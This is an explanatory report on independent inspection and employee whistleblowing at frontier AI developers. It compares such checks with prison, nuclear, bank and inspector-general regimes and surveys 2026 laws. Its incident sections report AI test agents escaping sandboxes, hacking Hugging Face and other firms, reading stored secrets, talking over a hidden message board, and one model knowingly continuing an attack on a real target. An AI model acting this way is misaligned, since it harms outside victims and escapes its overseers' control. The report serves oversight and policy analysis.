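# Independent inspection and internal whistleblowing channels at AI developers

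## What outsiders cannot see, and two ways to check it

A frontier AI developer trains AI models that are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Outsiders can test the products a developer sells and read what it chooses to publish, but they cannot see how it uses models it has not released, how well it secures them, or what its managers do when an employee raises a concern. There are two main ways to check. One is inspection, in which people the company does not control examine its records, systems, premises or staff. The other is reporting by employees, who can tell their managers, the board or someone outside about a danger, provided the company does not punish them for it.

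Inspectors have long worked on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat plants (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). AI developers have only begun to let inspectors in. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems at Anthropic in March 2026. Within a few months, several developers discovered that models they were testing internally could do real damage to people outside the company.

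### The incidents of 2026

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack. They put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and give it a break-in exercise. They turn off many of the usual safeguards to measure everything the model can do, so the test is safe only while the sandbox keeps the model contained.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company had never intended to release. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

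Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It alerted law enforcement and published a notice on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21, in a notice that also promised a technical report (OpenAI, 2026).

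Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which one of its Claude models entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside firm called Irregular, was open to the internet. The three models involved behaved differently. The oldest recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Another considered in its written reasoning that the target might be real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed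 the intrusion.

On August 5, the public learned that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside company during a test that also ran through Irregular. The news came from *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann), which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Meta confirmed it later that day. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta had learned of the hack from Irregular, and that OpenAI had disclosed another breach of the same kind earlier that week.

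A victim, a contractor, unnamed sources and one company's search of its own files brought these breaches to light. No inspector found any of them. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no policy then in force would have required anyone to report the Hugging Face breach, even to a government body. Most of the public record still consists of the companies' own accounts, which have gaps. For instance, Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the models.

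### What a test of the product would have missed

Outsiders have mostly scrutinized AI through evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator typically gets remote access to a version of the model, sends it tasks and scores the results. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out the systems and procedures around the model, and the summer's events support this objection.

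An evaluator could have tested every product OpenAI sold without testing the model that did most of the hacking. That model was part of the company's internal AI use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research and operations. Tests of a released model would also have revealed little about it, because customers receive models with safeguards that the internal tests lacked. OpenAI later reported that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same exercise can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product.

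Security is just as hard to judge from outside. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence in its evaluations, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the fact. In training, models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, and a defective task can reward cheating. The same paper reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic flagged over 10% of the tasks in its training mix for various defects. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use. A customer using Claude could not have discovered this.

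Outsiders also cannot see a developer's decisions to continue despite a warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the main attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

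That sequence could have happened without bad faith, but at least two groups inside the company had seen part of the problem before the people in charge of the July response understood it. In a letter after the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised a related question about how that company governs the decision to run a model with reduced safeguards.

Developers publish rules for some of these choices in safety frameworks, their published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do about them. OpenAI promises in its framework to halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Only people with access to the company's evidence can tell whether that promise applies to a given model. The newsletter Platformer asked OpenAI whether the model behind the Hugging Face attack had critical capabilities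 and got no answer.

Publishing more would help only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. It proposes giving independent experts access to the confidential material and having them publish conclusions that others can rely on. Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes this kind of auditing.

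### The basic terms

Several kinds of check go by similar names, and a company can do well on one while failing another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a model can do or tends to do | The break-in exercises that Anthropic ran in Irregular's environments |
| Inspection | Examination of an organisation's records, systems, premises or staff by people it does not control | METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026, where one person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents |
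| Audit | An inspection that checks an organisation's claims or conduct against a stated standard | The yearly compliance audit that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires of large frontier developers |
| Incident report | An organisation's account of a harmful or dangerous event, for the public or an authority | Anthropic's account of its three breaches |
| Grievance | A complaint from someone whom an organisation's conduct has affected and who wants a remedy | Hugging Face's report to law enforcement about the intrusion that turned out to be OpenAI's |
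| Whistleblowing | A report of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it through work | The disclosure of Meta's breach to a reporter, if the sources knew of it through their jobs |

METR's visit to Anthropic was also an embedded assessment, an inspection in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. An evaluation can be part of an inspection but is not one by itself, because testing a model reveals little about whether anybody at the company reads the alerts.

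The Hugging Face example fits its row imperfectly. A grievance mechanism is a procedure for affected people to complain to or about an organisation and seek a remedy, whereas Hugging Face went to law enforcement about an attacker it could not identify. Grievances also depend on the victim noticing the harm, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed it. Similarly, a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. OpenAI did not know about a breach for a week, so it could not report it during that time.

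An employee who tells a manager that a test is unsafe is a whistleblower, as is one who goes to the press. An internal reporting channel is a company's procedure for receiving and investigating such concerns. Escalation means passing an unresolved concern to someone with more authority, such as the board or a regulator. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made it. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm because of a report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, supports people inside AI companies who are considering whether and how to speak up.

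### Why inspection and reporting need each other

Suppose an inspector had arrived at OpenAI in mid-June 2026 with full access to its systems. The message board already existed, but it was inside a tool for distributing software packages, where nobody would expect to find a conversation, and the inspector would have had an entire company to search. The quickest way to find it would have been to ask the team that had seen it in late May. An inspector who is allowed to read documents but not to speak freely with staff has to guess where to look.

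The quantity of material makes this worse. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, they identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages, according to Forlini. METR publicly thanked OpenAI for the data and for arranging conversations with staff.

Employees need someone who can check their claims. A researcher may believe that a monitor misses a whole class of activity but be unable to prove it because another team controls the logs. Managers under pressure to ship may sincerely believe the opposite. If only those managers can settle the matter, the report goes no further. An inspector with access to the logs can find out who is right, which also protects the company when the employee is mistaken. Anthropic's reviewers presumably weren't hiding anything when they approved flawed training tasks,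 but a second reviewer might have caught some of their mistakes.

The Hugging Face case also shows that protection from retaliation is not enough to make a reporting channel work. Nobody has said that OpenAI silenced the team that noticed the message board in May, but what the team knew did not reach the people running the July response. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An inspector could examine rules like these, for example by tracing a few past warnings to see where each one went.

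Inspectors also depend on particular employees. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Whichever account is right, staff who fear for their jobs when they talk to inspectors will tell them less.

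### The case against both

Inspections and reporting channels take time, much of it from the people who have the least to spare. Charnock and colleagues, who favour embedded assessments, accept that these may slow or displace other work. Reporting channels also create work because somebody competent has to look into every concern, including the mistaken ones. This burden is real but hardly prohibitive for companies of this size, though it would be heavier for a small developer.

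Leaks are a more serious worry. An inspector on site will see trade secrets, some of them by accident, and an employee with a genuine concern may take out more confidential material than the concern requires. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this objection some support, because Anthropic's three breaches, Meta's and one of OpenAI's all arose in test environments from the same outside firm, Irregular. The parallel is loose, since Irregular was testing models rather than inspecting companies, but each additional party with access adds a chance of error. Companies may also fear what an inspector writes down. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office had already sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack when the technical report came out.

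Charnock and colleagues list four ways to limit this exposure: supervising the inspectors, physically separating them from unrelated work, limiting what they may take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they may join a competitor. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

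False reassurance is harder to prevent by design. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for several AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack should be a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously. A short inspection with a narrow remit could have the opposite effect, because more people will hear that it was independent than will learn what the inspectors did not examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days on the premises by three people, and is openly labeled as brief. OpenAI had asked them to look at the events of July 7 to 13. Those dates exclude the late-May sighting and the June 27 decision to carry on, so readers would be wrong to treat the investigation as a verdict on OpenAI's management. Reporting channels can also give false reassurance, since an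 absence of reports may mean that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid to report.

Brundage and colleagues share the concern, and warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They propose to address this partly by stating how much confidence an audit can support, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They place the best current practice at AAL-1, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now. Until that changes, a company that is hiding something can still receive a clean report, and its own staff are the people most likely to know the report is wrong.

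## How inspecting a company differs from inspecting a state institution

METR's staff entered Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 with each company's consent, and had no legal right to enter without it. Inspectors of prisons, government departments and nuclear programmes get their powers from a treaty or a statute, and the people who run these institutions usually cannot turn them away. Companies also differ from states in other ways, some of which make companies easier to control.

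| Question | State institution | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the inspector's power come from? | A treaty or statute | Mostly the company's consent |
| Who can refuse entry? | A few senior officials, on narrow grounds | The company, for any reason, unless a law overrides it |
| What are the grounds for secrecy? | National security, criminal investigations, personal privacy | Trade secrets, security, fear of lawsuits |
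| Who receives the findings? | The government, often a legislature, sometimes the public | Whoever the contract names |
| What follows a bad finding? | Publicity and political pressure, rarely a penalty | Possibly fines, lawsuits or lost customers |
| What protects staff who talk? | Often a clause in the law that created the inspector | A patchwork of laws, plus whatever the company promises |

### Three ways to inspect a state

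The best-known rules for visiting prisons are in the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture*, usually called OPCAT, which the General Assembly adopted in 2002. It provides for visits by an international subcommittee, which started with ten members and now has 25, and by a national body in each member state.

Both may enter any place of detention, see the records on how staff treat the people there, and choose whom to interview, with no guard in the room. OPCAT has no separate clause on surprise visits, but the right to make them follows from the visitors' freedom to choose where they go. A government can object to a visit by the subcommittee only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder at the prison. The protocol also covers privately run places of detention, so a company that runs a prison for the state must admit the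 same visitors.

OPCAT's ban on reprisals is unusually broad. No official may punish anyone for giving the visitors information, "whether true or false", so a guard who suspects abuse can speak before being certain. The rules on publication are weaker. The subcommittee sends its findings to the government in confidence and normally publishes them only if the government agrees. If a government refuses to cooperate, the UN's Committee against Torture can publish the report or make a public statement, but cannot impose a penalty.

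A US inspector general works inside the department he or she inspects. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the President appoints the inspectors general of the large departments and the Senate confirms them. They answer to the head of the department, who generally may not stop them from starting or finishing an investigation. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Justice, can block work on especially sensitive matters, but Congress then learns the reasons. Inspectors general have a right to their department's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors.

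US federal inspectors general cannot order anyone to fix a problem, and much of their influence therefore comes from their reports to Congress. Twice a year they report to the head of their department, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments. For particularly serious problems, the deadline is seven days. The Inspector General Act also bans reprisals against employees who bring them complaints, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or did not care whether it was true.

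The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, depend on the state's consent. A state signs an agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material, which inspectors then verify by counting, sampling and sealing it. The agency proposes each inspector by name, and under its standard agreement the state has 30 days to accept or reject them. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board. The agency gives notice of most routine inspections, 24 hours for the most sensitive material and a week for the rest, but it can make some unannounced.

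State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. Private companies run many of the plants, so the IAEA must protect any commercial secrets it learns. The companies have no agreement with the IAEA, but their government does, and national law requires them to admit inspectors. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The standard agreement has no equivalent of OPCAT's reprisal clause, so an engineer who tells inspectors about hidden material depends for protection on the laws of the state that hid it.

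### The right to enter a business

In the United States, the Constitution limits how government inspectors can enter a business. The main case is the Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A federal workplace-safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the firm, and nobody had complained about it. The owner asked for a warrant, which the inspector did not have. The Court sided with the owner because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes.

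To get a warrant, the agency only has to show that it chose the firm under a reasonable general plan, such as a schedule for inspecting a whole industry. It does not need evidence that the firm broke the law. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the visit can still be a surprise.

In a few industries, the government can inspect businesses without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned mines, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that laws allowing warrantless inspections of commercial property do not necessarily violate the Fourth Amendment. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a Brooklyn junkyard, set out a test for closely regulated industries. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary for that purpose. The statute must also provide an adequate substitute for a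 warrant, by making clear to owners that inspections will happen and by limiting when, where and what inspectors may search.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept this exception narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

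The Supreme Court has not decided whether frontier AI developers belong on that list. A developer could argue that its industry is young and lightly regulated, and that the majority in *Patel* wanted to keep the exception narrow. A government could reply that the same majority stressed how little danger hotels pose to the public, which is harder to say of a company whose models have broken into other firms' servers. A legislator would be unwise to rely on the government winning that argument. A safer law would let inspectors apply for a warrant, or give the company a quick hearing before it has to hand over its records.

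That could cause delays when time matters most, since an AI agent can do a lot of damage in a few days and a company can delete logs even faster. *Patel* suggests a partial answer. The Court observed that police who feared tampering could guard a hotel's register while they waited for a decision. An AI law could similarly require a company to preserve its logs while a judge considers its objection.

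None of these cases restricts METR, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government and those acting for it. METR enters under an agreement with the company and gets only the access the company grants. At OpenAI, for example, its investigators could not query the model involved in the attack or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note. Lawmakers have begun to write inspection powers specifically for AI, as in an amendment the British government proposed in October 2026. Smith (2026) criticises how little time Parliament had to examine it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

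### Secrets, and the people who know them

The US Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies, such as national security. Private companies have no such duty, so a journalist cannot use the act to demand logs from Anthropic. If Anthropic gives the logs to an agency, the journalist can request them from the agency, but another exemption covers any trade secrets or confidential business information they contain.

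A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Careless sharing can destroy the protection, so companies have a legal reason to be strict. Training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could easily qualify. Much of what a safety inspector wants to know, such as how many alerts nobody read or who approved restarting a test, is embarrassing to the company but less valuable to competitors. However, it is often in the same documents as the valuable information.

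States have faced a similar problem with classified files. They usually give some inspectors security clearance and restrict what those inspectors can publish, instead of exempting the files from inspection. Companies could do the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the industry as systemically opaque in key areas and recommends combining public disclosure with outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, partly because each can reveal information that the others miss.

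Employees of a private company also have weaker protection than public employees when they talk. American public employees can sometimes invoke the First Amendment against their employer because it is the government, but private employees cannot. Most private employees also work "at will", so the company can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Some statutes forbid retaliation for specific kinds of reports, including certain safety reports at AI developers. But OPCAT and the Inspector General Act explicitly protect people for talking to the inspector, whereas a private employee who talks to METR may have to work out whether a statute written for something else covers the conversation.

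### What companies declined to do in 2026

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, did not get access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and similar American organisations did get access. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before release.

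The institute could not legally compel companies to cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models, hear about incidents, or get a response when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety. Computer Weekly had reported in 2024 that MPs were worried about developers failing to provide the early access they had promised. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a later government promise to put the institute on a statutory footing. In November 2026 the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap.

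It is unclear how far the Mythos decision was Anthropic's own, and the company did not answer ITPro's request for an explanation. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributes the Mythos decision to pressure from Washington. If that is right, Anthropic felt much less free to go against its own government's wishes than Britain's.

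A month before the launch, the institute had revealed that agents running on the earlier Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. No evidence links this to the refusal. Still, a company that submits to testing voluntarily can stop after an unwelcome finding, and outsiders may never learn whether the finding was the reason.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House changed its mind and the institute regained access after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

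American politicians also had trouble getting answers. Twenty-two members of Congress wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on August 10 about the three breaches the company had found in its own test runs. They asked Anthropic to release the logs and answer 17 questions, including how often in the past year a model in internal use had left its permitted environment, obtained credentials nobody had issued to it, or evaded monitoring (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

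Anthropic replied on August 24, the deadline. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because it omitted the logs, did not fully answer most of the questions, and did not address the one about internal models. The reply did disclose, among other things, that Anthropic had started its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI revealed its own failure. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs, and gave the company until September 15 to answer in full.

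Casar's letter presents one side of an argument. Anthropic could have had good reasons to withhold the raw logs, since a record of a successful break-in may expose the victim's weaknesses or show others how to repeat it. Withholding the number of times a model had escaped is much harder to defend, because that number would be of little use to a competitor or a hacker.

Anthropic also preferred to give access to outside reviewers. It had promised an independent review by METR, and on September 9 it offered "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's incidents, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Casar had already rejected this kind of substitute in a parallel letter to OpenAI, writing that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release. That is true,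 but experts with access may understand the logs better than the public would, and they can see material that nobody should publish. However, this arrangement lets the company choose both the experts and the questions.

Individual members of Congress can send a company questions by letter, but they cannot compel it to answer. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena. An inspector general who puts the same questions to a federal department has a legal right to the relevant records.

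### States can refuse too

Legal rights of access do not help much when a state ignores them. Australia ratified OPCAT in 2017, yet in October 2022 the UN subcommittee suspended a visit there, and later cancelled it, because it could not get into several places of detention in New South Wales and Queensland. The IAEA safeguards system also lets every state refuse inspectors. In September 2023, Iran used this right to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group there.

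Inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal by the President who appoints them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors. In a much smaller dispute in the UK, the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the AI Security Institute complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne 2026).

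Governments can pressure a company in far more ways than anyone can pressure a government. They can fine a company, sue it, refuse it a licence or stop buying from it. In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and OpenAI agreed to limit its next release after a White House request (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). By August, both companies needed government approval for the partners who got early access to their models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

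Large customers also have leverage over a company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude in defence contracts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected and that the company would challenge the designation in court. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, after a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

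None of these measures punished a company for refusing an inspection. The Pentagon dispute, for example, was about the limits Anthropic wanted to place on military uses of Claude. A government could make inspection a condition of its contracts or export licences, and companies would probably respond quickly. However, governments can also use the same leverage against inspectors. In September 2026, the White House used its influence to keep a foreign inspector out.

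### Private companies with government inspectors on site

Government inspectors who work on site at nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses have far greater legal powers than METR has had.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The plant's owner must give them free office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The commission publishes most of its inspection reports.

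The largest national banks also have resident examiners, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their reports are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them, partly because a bad report could start a run. Federal inspectors at slaughterhouses examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. Meat without their mark of inspection cannot legally be sold, so a plant that loses its inspectors has to stop.

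Although these companies are not on the short list of closely regulated industries in *Patel*, they need a licence, a charter or a grant of inspection to operate, and they accept inspectors as a condition of getting it. Frontier AI developers need no comparable permission to train a model.

Employee-level access would carry over to AI developers most easily. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving inspectors the same access as company staff who do similar risk assessments, and requiring the company to explain any refusal. Access to computer systems would matter more to an AI inspector than office space, since most of the evidence is in logs and code. The nuclear rule against warning coworkers about an inspector's visit would also be easy to copy, because an inspector with a suitable account could read the alerts without anyone preparing for it. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since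 the United States has resident inspectors at more than 50 nuclear sites and the country has only a handful of frontier AI developers.

Nuclear plants are a better model than banks for deciding whether to publish inspection reports on AI developers, because an AI developer has no depositors who might rush to withdraw their money after a critical report. An unpatched security hole would justify delaying part of a report, but not keeping all of it secret indefinitely.

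The slaughterhouse model is harder to copy. A meat inspector can hold back a diseased carcass before it reaches a customer, but the breaches of 2026 happened during internal tests, before there was a product to hold back. A rule that only blocked releases would not have prevented them. A rule could instead require an inspector's approval for particular dangerous steps, such as running a hacking test with the safeguards turned off. The inspector would still need a standard for refusing approval. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant with detailed licence conditions, whereas an AI inspector would often have only the developer's safety framework, which the developer wrote and can change.

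A permanent presence also does not guarantee that anyone will act on what the inspectors find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the legal power to demand changes, but they did not use it in time.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessments, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has committed to a continuing arrangement. The companies could write several of these rules into a contract now, including private interviews and an OPCAT-style ban on reprisals. They could also adopt the IAEA's approach to choosing inspectors, which would let a company object to an individual but require it to justify repeated objections to a third party. A contract could also let the inspectors tell the public if the company ended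 their access early, but it could not stop the company from declining to renew.

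## Giving inspectors legal authority

A law can require a developer to keep admitting inspectors, but no American statute in force as of December 2026 does so. Illinois has passed a law that will require yearly audits from 2028. The European Union can already demand documents and test models, though perhaps not models that a company doesn't release. The other laws either regulate auditors or require companies to publish information, and Congress has not yet passed any law on the subject.

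| Law | Who it covers | What outsiders can check | Who sees the result | Largest penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Nothing directly; companies publish a safety framework and summarise internal-use risk for the state | The public (framework); the state's emergency office (summaries) | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
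| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | The auditors' own competence and independence | A state agency; the public, through a registry | Loss of official status, referral to the state's attorney general | Criteria due by January 2028; compulsory registration from January 2029 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large developers, defined as in SB 53 | Compliance with the act, checked yearly by an independent auditor | The public (redacted), the state's emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
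| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Nothing directly; companies publish a more detailed framework | The public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties from about 10²⁵ calculations | Documents and the model itself, checked by the European Commission or its experts | The Commission, in confidence | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement from August 2026 |
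| Code of Practice (EU) | Companies that sign it | New models, tested by independent evaluators | The Commission | None of its own | Enforcement from August 2026, through the AI Act |

### Laws that require companies to publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Most of the later American laws and bills copy this definition.

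Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess these risks, protect their model weights and use outside assessors. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that the framework is binding. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face that fine.

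Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal AI use. This rule comes closest to covering the activity behind the Hugging Face attack. It is weak because a company that assesses little has little to report, the company writes the summary itself, and SB 53 gives the office no power to visit and check it.

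SB 53's rule on reporting incidents has a gap too, because it covers losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer to get around the controls. The act also requires large developers to run an internal reporting channel and bans retaliation against staff who report certain dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, but they will not need an audit. New York amended the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and some summaries still mix the two versions of the act. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk, which comes from the original text. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) treats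 the amended act as following the same template as California's law.

### The first compulsory audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

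The auditor's report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can take a company to court under the act. Skipping the audit carries the same fines as other violations.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That description is fair, although the company still picks and pays the auditor. Because no state official enters the company's premises, the constitutional limits on government searches have not yet become an issue.

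California, by contrast, is regulating auditors before requiring audits. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them, but the amount cannot depend on the result. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the scheme voluntary. Companies may have some incentive to use it, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit as evidence, though not conclusive evidence.

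AB 1405 is stricter with the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or punish their own employees for whistleblowing, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, expects the two laws to lay the groundwork for compulsory audits. However, Illinois will need auditors a year before California starts registering them.

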